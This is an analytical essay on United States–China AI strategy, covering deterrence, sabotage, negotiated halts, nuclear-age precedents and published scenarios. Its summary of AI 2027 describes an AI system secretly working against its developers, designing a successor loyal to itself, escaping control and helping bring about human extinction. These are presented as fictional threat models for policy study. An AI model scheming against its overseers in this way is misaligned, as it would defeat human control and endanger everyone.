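Some researchers would rather remove the motive for an attack than threaten one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince others that it would not abuse a decisive advantage. If others are very confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and use it against them, reassuring them may require technical breakthroughs. If they are only worried, more modest steps could keep them from becoming worried enough to attack. In the strike example, lowering the rival's estimate of the danger from 30 to 15 percent would be enough, even if the rival did not fully trust the United States.

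Delaney suggests building the promise into the AI. American models could have instructions not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any new model without the same instructions. A foreign government would need some way to check these instructions, and the United States might not want to accept such a strict limit. He also points out that even a dominant United States might leave China alone, because a confrontation would disrupt trade and could still put some American cities at risk.

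Mazarr proposes that China and the United States formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He would combine this with close monitoring of Chinese AI, continued American investment, and a broad effort to make society and AI infrastructure harder to damage. He calls this a Resilient Equilibrium. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly favours resilience over racing or restricting AI, and also proposes developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

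This approach conflicts with MAIM, whose supporters want AI projects to remain vulnerable. A rival has little to gain from attacking a well-protected project, but while the protection is being built, it has a reason to attack before it loses the chance. The United States could lower this risk by making its promises credible before hardening its data centres, and by accepting measures that make China more secure. In the strike example, if secure nuclear forces reduced China's loss under American dominance from 100 to 40, even a 30 percent fear would make a strike worth 6, less than its cost of 10.

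### Conditions for a negotiated halt

Deterrence and agreement can support each other. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary states would reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. They also think the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to set up the necessary inspections. Delaney argues that if China feared superintelligence enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects. American leaders could then present a slowdown as a response to their own safety worries rather than to Chinese threats. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

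The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, explicitly allows the use of force. Its article on "Protective Actions" would let members act against a state trying to build superintelligence, with narrowly targeted air strikes as a last resort if diplomacy failed. Scher and colleagues say similar agreements often leave such threats unstated. They prefer to write them down so that everyone knows the consequences and the text can limit when a state may use force. Any attack would have to stop once the danger was over.

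That limit makes escalation less likely but could make cheating more attractive. Suppose that keeping to the halt is worth 50 to each of two countries, and that a secret project, if nobody stops it, is worth 80 after allowing for the risk of disaster. If a cheater who is caught simply goes back to the halt, it still gets 50, so it loses nothing by trying. With a penalty of 10 for getting caught, cheating is worse on average than keeping to the halt once the chance of detection exceeds 75 percent. With a penalty of 50, that threshold falls to 37.5 percent. A halt therefore needs a penalty that lasts after the project has ended, such as giving up chips or losing access to new ones, and the penalty must be harsher if inspections are weaker.

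## Precedents from the nuclear age

With nuclear weapons, governments have already had to choose between attacking a rival's programme, negotiating limits and waiting. The United States alone had the atomic bomb from July 1945 until August 1949. During that time it neither stopped the Soviet programme by force nor reached an agreement to control it. An AI leader deciding what to do about its rivals is more like the United States in those four years than like either side in the later nuclear standoff that gave MAIM its name.

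### Proposals for preventive war

Many people in the United States and Britain wanted to use the American atomic monopoly before it ended, including generals such as Curtis LeMay and Carl Spaatz, journalists, and political thinkers (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on the Soviet Union's nuclear facilities unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

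The idea of preventive war also reached President Truman. In December 1947 an official board that had evaluated bomb tests at Bikini concluded that only offensive measures could generally protect the country from a surprise attack. It wanted the government to redefine aggression so that the armed forces could strike first. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff marked the board's paragraphs on this for Truman's attention and did not try to discredit them. Truman later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Preventive war never became official policy, and in 1950 the head of the Air Force dismissed General Orvil Anderson as commandant of the Air War College for publicly recommending it.

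The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war, hoping to make it accept a world government, or at least international control of atomic energy, and so avoid a worse war later. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) shows that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly expected the Soviets to give in. In a private letter in May 1948, however, he wrote that he did not think they would yield without war. The argument for using an AI lead to restrain rivals resembles his plan and has a similar weakness, because a leader that only meant to threaten has to fight or back down if the rival refuses.

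### Why the United States did not attack

An attack would probably not have destroyed the Soviet nuclear programme. Zaidi and Dafoe report that its facilities were widely spread and that American planners had great difficulty choosing targets. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and the planners did not know these figures. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes a plan that called for 196 bombs when the country had nine. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), the armed forces also lacked teams to assemble the few bombs they had. In 1949 an official study estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry without appreciably weakening the public's will to fight.

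In a war, the Soviet Union could not have retaliated with atomic bombs, but its army could probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe give a crude estimate of millions of Soviet deaths, hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies, and tens of thousands of American combat deaths. The American public was tired of war and wanted its soldiers home.

American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years, so they did not think the danger was close. Zaidi and Dafoe think credible news of Soviet progress could have given the advocates of war the occasion they lacked. If so, American ignorance may have helped keep the peace, and closer monitoring could have made an American attack more likely.

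The monopoly also gave the United States less influence than some had hoped. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, came to support international control partly because the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut Berlin's land links with western Germany. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* finds this puzzling because, under the basic logic of deterrence, Moscow should have waited for its own bomb before challenging Washington directly.

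An AI leader could also find that it does not know where to strike and that its rival can hurt the leader's allies by other means. China can also retaliate with nuclear weapons, which makes attacking it much riskier than attacking the Soviet Union would have been in 1948. But a leader might be more willing to use AI that could disable a rival's computers without killing anyone than to drop atomic bombs.

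### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons in stages. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The agency would spread these plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the agreement collapsed. Countries could run their own nuclear power stations under licence.

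Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June. OSTI's *International Control* explains that the committee had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on punishments that no country could veto. He also wanted the process to start with a survey of Soviet resources and the United States to keep its bombs until the end.

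Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to reveal this information before the United States decided whether to proceed. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have taken the information and then withdrawn.

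Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that disarmament come first instead. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each would punish violators under its own laws. The United States would have had to disarm before it knew whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

In December, ten members of the commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further.

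Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection. But he had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. American support was weak too. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost hope by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda.

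Two of the obstacles would also affect an agreement on AI. Each step usually requires one side to give up more than the other, so both worry that the agreement will fail halfway through. And inspections thorough enough to reassure one country can show it where to attack the other. The Soviet Union had reason to fear that inspectors would help American bombers find their targets. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement on AI carries a similar risk, because each country would have to report where its chips are. One advantage of the draft is that the United States and China would both register their chips from the start.

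Zaidi and Dafoe think the United States and the Soviet Union would have found a balanced bargain more easily if they had been equal in both nuclear and conventional arms. This counts against Anthropic's view that talks with China are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large lead. It also conflicts with Gan's model, in which a smaller lead in chips makes a pause harder to sustain. These sources focus on different effects of equality, which makes it easier to share the burdens of an agreement but leaves each side less time to respond if the other cheats.

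Other features make AI harder to control than the atom was in 1946. States controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, when its commercial value was still unclear. Private companies develop AI, and businesses around the world already use it, so an international agency that took over every dangerous project would disrupt far more than a nuclear agency would have. Software is also easy to copy. Someone who steals a finished model needs only enough chips to run it, while bomb plans are not enough to build a bomb without uranium and a reactor.

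By 1946, people had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Zaidi and Dafoe think this and the recent world war helped make such a radical proposal acceptable. AI has caused no comparable disaster. Still, a government with a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon did adopt a plan to hand it over, even if some of its officials never expected to. In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), Signore Galilei draws a more modest lesson, that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than giving one body a monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, was much weaker than the body Baruch had proposed.

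### How American intelligence misjudged the Soviet bomb

How soon other countries would build a bomb was a crucial question for American policy, as Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* points out. A CIA office produced the official answers, and Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces how they changed:

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date | How far the test beat the earliest date |
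|---|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 | At least 4 months |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given | 4 months |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 | At least 16 months |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | 10 months |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | 10 months |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these estimates and almost four years before the most probable date. In July 1948 the analysts had thought a test was most likely five years away, but it came in less than 14 months. The CIA's director later told Congress that the error was only a few months, which is roughly true of the earliest date but not of the date his agency considered most likely.

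In the July 1948 report to Truman, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the analysts admitted that they still could not determine the project's exact status. But they gave too much weight to the supply of uranium. The United States and Britain had taken control of the main foreign sources of rich ore and restricted exports of equipment, and the analysts assumed that this was holding the Soviet Union back. They did not know that it was using poorer deposits in the Urals.

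The analysts also had evidence that should have made them doubt the uranium figures. In January 1947, reports from a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany showed that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. American factories made three to five tons of calcium a year. Calcium this pure can separate uranium metal from ore, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys instead. A declassified estimate from July 1949, published by the National Security Archive, mentions evidence that the Soviet Union had finished what looked like a plutonium extraction plant, but it still gives mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb.

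The American timetable was another poor guide, because the Soviet Union did not have to repeat all the American work. It had German scientists and published American information, and it knew that a bomb was possible. Its spies also saved it a year or two, according to Burr (2009).

Analysts could make the same kind of mistake if they judge Chinese AI mainly by its supply of advanced chips and overlook better methods and distillation. They can test the models that Chinese companies release, which is an advantage over their predecessors, who had no Soviet bomb to examine until the first test. But they have less room for error, because a mistake of ten months would be longer than the American lead of about seven months.

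### Detecting the test

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. The dust set off the 112th alert of a new detection network. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. Burr describes how American and British planes then gathered more samples, while the US Navy found traces of the explosion in rainwater from Alaska and Washington. Two laboratories independently confirmed that the material came from a recent nuclear explosion, and weather experts traced the air back to estimate when the explosion had happened. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. Three days earlier, CIA analysts had still given mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

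The network was ready only just in time. The Army gave its air force the task of building it in September 1947, but an interim version was not running routinely until the spring of 1949. Many policymakers had opposed the programme because they were so confident of the American lead.

The test left clear physical evidence in the dust on the filters. Outsiders may be able to measure the power an AI training run uses, but nothing physical marks the moment when a model becomes dangerous. A government that waited for similar evidence of a dangerous model might learn that a rival had built one only when the rival used it.

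Even detecting a rival's progress correctly and early does not necessarily calm a race. The United States responded to the 1949 Soviet test by developing the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, and the test also helped prompt a plan for massive military spending. The Soviet Union had kept its project secret partly to avoid such a reaction. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, news about a rival supports restraint when it shows that the rival has stopped, but the 1949 test showed that the rival had caught up.

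### Attacks on weaker states' programmes

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear weapons option before the attack, without a firm commitment from its leaders. Afterwards its leaders began a secret weapons programme with far more staff and money. The programme enriched uranium at hidden sites instead of making plutonium in a visible reactor. Foreign intelligence services missed much of it, and UN inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

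Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Critics answer that Osirak was under international inspection, with French technicians on site, so Iraq would have struggled to make a bomb with it anyway. The raid removed one route to a bomb, but it probably strengthened Iraq's determination to find another.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, probably because of the worm. The New York Times reported in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration estimated the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at 18 months to two years. Other experts were sceptical, because Iran's production of enriched uranium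 soon recovered and kept growing.

In June 2025 first Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. The attack damaged the programme but also made it harder to monitor, which would be a drawback for a leader that depends on inspections.

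The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so when they had already fought the target country, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policies differed sharply. American officials might see China in similar terms, but China has nuclear weapons, so it falls outside the scope of the study.

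A copy of a trained AI model stored elsewhere would survive an attack on a data centre, whereas Iran had to rebuild or replace its broken centrifuges. The attacker could still delay the next model by destroying chips that the rival could not easily replace. Even a temporary delay might be valuable. American officials claimed that Stuxnet set Iran back by 18 months to two years, which did not end its programme but would be roughly three times the present American lead in AI. Iraq's response to Osirak suggests that the rival would then build a larger and better-hidden project.

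### Satellites and arms limits

Surveillance helped the United States and the Soviet Union restrain themselves once they had agreed on limits that satellites could check. American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in 1960 and helped show that the supposed Soviet lead in missiles did not exist. In 1972 the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of long-range missile launchers and limited missile defences. Each side used its own satellites and other instruments to check the other, and both promised not to interfere with these checks or hide weapons from them. Neither had to admit inspectors, which avoided much of the conflict between openness and security that had troubled the Baruch Plan.

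The negotiators limited launchers partly because missile silos and submarines are large enough for satellites to count. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, and both countries went on to fit several to each one, so their arsenals kept growing. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, which supports controls on AI, acknowledges that the SALT treaties did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals but argues that they prepared the way for treaties that did. The 1991 treaty that cut long-range weapons relied on inspectors as well as satellites.

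Satellites can find large data centres, as they can missile silos, but cannot show what is inside. A treaty that limited only the number of large sites would still let developers get more out of each chip, much as the superpowers put more warheads on each missile when treaties limited launchers. To limit what the chips do, countries would need the closer checks described in the section on detection.

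The superpowers also had time to argue about violations. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the treaty on missile defences. The Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar, and the United States stayed in the treaty throughout. One radar could not have overturned the balance between arsenals of thousands of warheads. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of retaliating, while AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. A violation of an AI treaty might therefore matter within months, far too soon for a six-year dispute to settle it.

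### How the choice of cases limits the lessons

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the years of the American monopoly are a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. The Soviet Union got the bomb and no nuclear war followed, but this does not prove that waiting was safe. They therefore recommend learning from how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions, rather than from the outcome.

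The record of attacks has a different bias, because states do not choose their targets at random. If they attack the most determined governments, those governments will often rebuild, and the attacks will seem to have caused determination that was already there. Writers can also pick the example that suits their argument. The bombing of Osirak suggests that attacks backfire, but Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007 and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. Some successes may be missing from the record, since a government that gave up its programme for fear of an attack has little reason to say so, and saboteurs may keep their most successful operations secret.

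Historians have studied Soviet decisions much less than American ones, so Zaidi and Dafoe rely mostly on American sources. We therefore know more about why Washington did not attack than about how Moscow would have answered an ultimatum like the one Russell wanted.

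## Written scenarios of what a leader does with its lead

Three detailed scenarios each follow a decision by a country that leads in AI to several possible outcomes. Historians can't do this because they can study only the choices that governments actually made. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose example Gan used, published AI 2027 in April 2025 and AI 2040 in July 2026. Anthropic published the third, a paper on the United States and China that sketches two versions of 2028, in May 2026.

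### A two-month lead

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which starts three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. In mid-2026 China's government merges the country's AI research into one national effort, which is about six months behind OpenBrain. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks.

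By October 2027 OpenBrain's lead over China is down to about two months. Its newest system, Agent-4, does research faster than people can follow, and staff find evidence that it is working against them. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The committee votes six to four to continue in one of the story's two endings, and by the same margin to slow down in the other.

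If OpenBrain continues, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. China's AI has also escaped its makers' control. Both governments rely on their AI for advice and sign a treaty to replace the two systems with a joint one that is supposed to keep the peace. The two AIs design it to serve themselves, and humanity dies out in 2030.

If OpenBrain slows down, the US government first makes other American companies sell it most of their computing power, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20 to 50 percent. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025), OpenBrain switches to designs whose reasoning people can read, and outside researchers join the safety work. It then builds a superintelligence that obeys a committee of its leaders and government officials. China's AI is also misaligned, but it is weaker. The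 United States makes a deal with that AI, rather than with Beijing, trading resources in space for its cooperation.

The second ending depends on the warning signs appearing before the vote, the extra chips making up for the lost time, and researchers solving alignment within months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, does not think that timeline for alignment is realistic. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he says that three months is nowhere near enough and that the work will probably take more than a year.

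Even in the better ending, a handful of people control the most powerful AI. In both endings, the governments also rely on AI systems to negotiate a deal that people could not check on their own.

### A lead of one to two years

In the better of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the leader has far more time. Washington has closed the routes by which Chinese developers get American chips and has curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling further away, so a major new capability released in 2028 reaches China only in 2029 or 2030. In the worse scenario, Washington has done neither, and Chinese models trail by a few months. China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries.

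Epoch AI has measured an average lag of seven months since 2023, and a lag of a few months is not much shorter. The worse version therefore resembles the present, but with much stronger AI on both sides.

Anthropic expects a large lead to help safety because it thinks a near-tie discourages caution. It also says that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. In an American government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are evidence of weaker safeguards in China, but they do not show that a close race caused the weakness or that a larger lead would fix it.

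A wide gap would also not slow the American companies by itself, because they could still be only weeks apart from each other. The US government would have to bind all of them at once by law, and Anthropic describes no such law in either version. It says the lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules.

Anthropic also expects the lead to help in talks with China, but Tegmark's objection to Amodei's entente applies here too, since pursuing such a lead could make China race. Anthropic doesn't examine this risk in its better scenario, where Beijing learns that it will fall further behind every year, yet neither starts a crash programme nor sabotages American data centres. Anthropic says only that the American advantage deters aggression. By the reasoning in the section on sabotage, a rival that expects to keep losing ground has the most reason to act early.

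Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that export controls have probably made cooperation less likely. He worries more about chip smuggling than about the resentment the controls cause, which some people blame. If China's government does not know where its smuggled chips are, it cannot prove that it is keeping an agreement, even if it wants to. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them. Anthropic also wants better enforcement, which would deal with smuggling but not resentment.

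Anthropic's advice would protect its own sales. It asks Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and it wants tighter limits on its Chinese competitors' access to chips and more exports of American AI. The link it draws between a close race and weaker safety still deserves to be taken seriously, since the one-shot models often produce the same result independently. But Anthropic, which benefits from a large lead, chose the two futures it compares and left out one in which the countries are close in the race and inspect each other.

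### Five plans

The AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 American election, and the new president has five options.

| Plan | What the United States does | How it deals with China |
|---|---|---|
| A | Slows down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 | Verified agreement |
| B | Spends its lead on safety and tries to make the lead last longer | Sabotage of Chinese AI |
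| C | Spends part of its lead on safety | Race, with some guardrails |
| D | Continues at full speed | Race |
| S | Stops creating new AI models but keeps using existing ones | Agreement to halt |

In this story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. Under Plan A, AI reaches the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s. Development then pauses while many of these systems work on alignment, and the pause can continue if they do not succeed.

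The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then locate existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, reports that they could track 98.5 percent of existing chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

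The secret project in the scenario would stay behind because it could try far fewer ideas. It has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about 23 days at the chip speed used in the section on detection. But the world has around 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half of them do AI research, so everyone else together has 200 times as much computing power for experiments.

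A secret project would fall less far behind if it could copy other people's ideas. Plan A makes copying easier because companies have to publish how they train their models, including their designs and methods, so that outsiders can spot dangerous practices. To limit what a secret project could learn, the planners want most progress to come from adding chips rather than better methods.

### The threat behind Plan A

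More chips would make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. In Kokotajlo's example, countries are one year from superintelligence in 2029. If they kept adding chips under an agreement and it failed in 2033, they might be only a month away. The same problem arises in Gan's model of two countries.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the data centres that the other has built since the agreement began. New chips could stop working unless the rival country regularly supplies a code. The countries could also build their new data centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's homeland. Under MAIM, states threaten sabotage whether or not the target agrees, whereas under Plan A both sides deliberately make their new data centres vulnerable so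 that a breakdown of the agreement would be less bloody.

Carrying out the threat would remove chips, but any better methods that researchers had found since 2029 would survive, so a new race would still be faster than the old one. The penalty is also very large, and it would grow as both economies came to depend on the new data centres. Kokotajlo counts this as a reason for both countries to keep the agreement. But a government would hardly wreck both economies over a minor violation, so the two sides would need milder penalties as well.

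### Why Plan B ranks below Plan A

Plan B comes closest to the argument that a careful leader should use its lead to restrain its rivals. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo gives several reasons for preferring Plan A. A country that expects American superintelligence to cancel out its nuclear weapons or take over its economy may go to war first, and sabotage would frighten it further. Under Plan A other countries can catch up, so they have less to fear. Plan A also spreads AI among many companies, while racing could leave a few executives or officials in control of it, which Kokotajlo thinks should worry Americans as much as foreigners. And an agreement allows years for safety work, whereas he expects a country that is still racing to have only a few months for it.

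But the comparison is biased against Plan B. In the short stories that accompany Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance, whereas in Plan A it does. In a harder test, the United States would offer full inspections and China would refuse them, leaving the president to choose among the other plans.

Plan C may also be better than its description suggests, because the leader could have more time for safety. Kokotajlo says that under this plan the United States can slow down by only a few months before China wins. But he also thinks that slowing the United States would be the most effective way to slow China, because so much Chinese progress comes from American work. Suppose the American lead is seven months and the United States drops to half speed. China would catch up in 14 months if it kept its pace, but would need 28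 if having less to copy slowed it by a quarter.

Kokotajlo has moved partly in this direction. He now thinks the story should perhaps have started with regulation at home, followed by an approach to China if China raced ahead. One rule he suggests would require American companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and 20 percent for research and training. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent.

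Plan S also remains open. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a team member says it might even be better than Plan A.

### The bargain over relative power

The United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still fail to agree. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that two countries facing a common danger would still have to settle which of them keeps the lead, who sets the limits on capability, who inspects data centres with military links, and how to divide the gains. He also objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

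Astral Codex Ten argues that China would consent to a deal because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. But the United States has a reason to refuse because it is ahead, and Kokotajlo guesses that it is less likely than China to want a deal. In his version, the United States gives up its lead in methods and locks in part of its lead in chips. He has no strong opinion on the exact terms and expects the two sides to haggle over them.

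The American concession is harder to reverse than the Chinese one, because China cannot unlearn methods that American companies have published, while the American advantage in chips lasts only as long as China respects it. The Baruch Plan had a similar problem, since the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources before the United States gave up its bombs. The exchange might be fairer if American companies published in stages, each matched by a Chinese step that is equally hard to reverse, though a good method may be difficult to split into stages.

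Friedman's objection seems to me the most serious.

 

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement fears that researchers will find a way to train superintelligence on modest hardware. Controlling large data centres would then be useless, so the commenter wants to restrict the sharing of research instead. Someone replied that if only the two governments knew such a method, each could run it in secret, so the restriction might buy time but wouldn't keep the agreement stable.

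Some readers called chip tracking a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that people in technology tend to mistake ordinary regulation for dictatorship. The rules mostly concern large data centres, which Kokotajlo estimates hold about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI, so no one would have to search private laptops.

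Plan A leaves AI companies in private hands, but a reader of the announcement argues that the US government might take them over if they became unpopular and their products looked like weapons. In AI 2027, the government goes part of the way towards such a takeover by pooling the companies' chips.

### What scenarios can reveal

In a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo discusses "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by describing, step by step, a world that adopts it. This can expose steps that a short proposal skips. For example, someone writing a year-by-year scenario of a pause has to explain what happens to the chips that countries add during it, which a call for a pause can leave out. Writing out the inspections also shows why smuggled chips matter to a government that wants to prove its honesty.

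Detail also makes a scenario's inconsistencies easier to find, such as the few months that AI 2027 allows for alignment. But it makes the scenario less likely even as it makes it more convincing. If a scenario needed 20 independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of happening, the whole sequence would have a 12 percent chance.

The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under it at roughly 15 percent. The story illustrates these judgements but does not support them. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

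The three scenarios are also not independent evidence, because one group wrote two of them and Americans imagined the Chinese decisions in all three. A scenario's influence doesn't show that it is accurate, either. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President Vance read AI 2027, while a commenter in *AI 2040 Plan A thread* suspects that much of the newer scenario is too strange to persuade policymakers.

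### How AI 2027's predictions have fared

As of December 2026, the most dramatic events in AI 2027 were still in the future. The scenario predicts AI with superhuman coding ability in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research, a milestone between those two, is now the end of 2028, up to about a year later than in the scenario.

AI 2027's early predictions about capability look fairly good. Astral Codex Ten credits it with foreseeing the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026 and something like the government's dispute with Anthropic over Claude Fable, though the blogger co-wrote AI 2027 and may be more inclined to remember its successes. The scenario also predicted that the length of coding tasks AI can complete would grow faster than exponentially. Kokotajlo believes this is happening but concedes that METR's test, which has become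 too easy for the best models, can't settle the question.

AI 2027 has a mixed record on the race itself. It put China six months behind in mid-2026, close to the seven months that Epoch AI measures. But it put its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead of American competitors, while real American companies now overtake each other within weeks. It also had China merging its AI companies' research into a national project. That has not visibly happened, and China's published plans emphasise wide adoption. Both misses affect the central decision in the story, because a real company in OpenBrain's position could not slow down for long without losing first place to an American competitor, and might be facing a Chinese government that had not yet decided to race.
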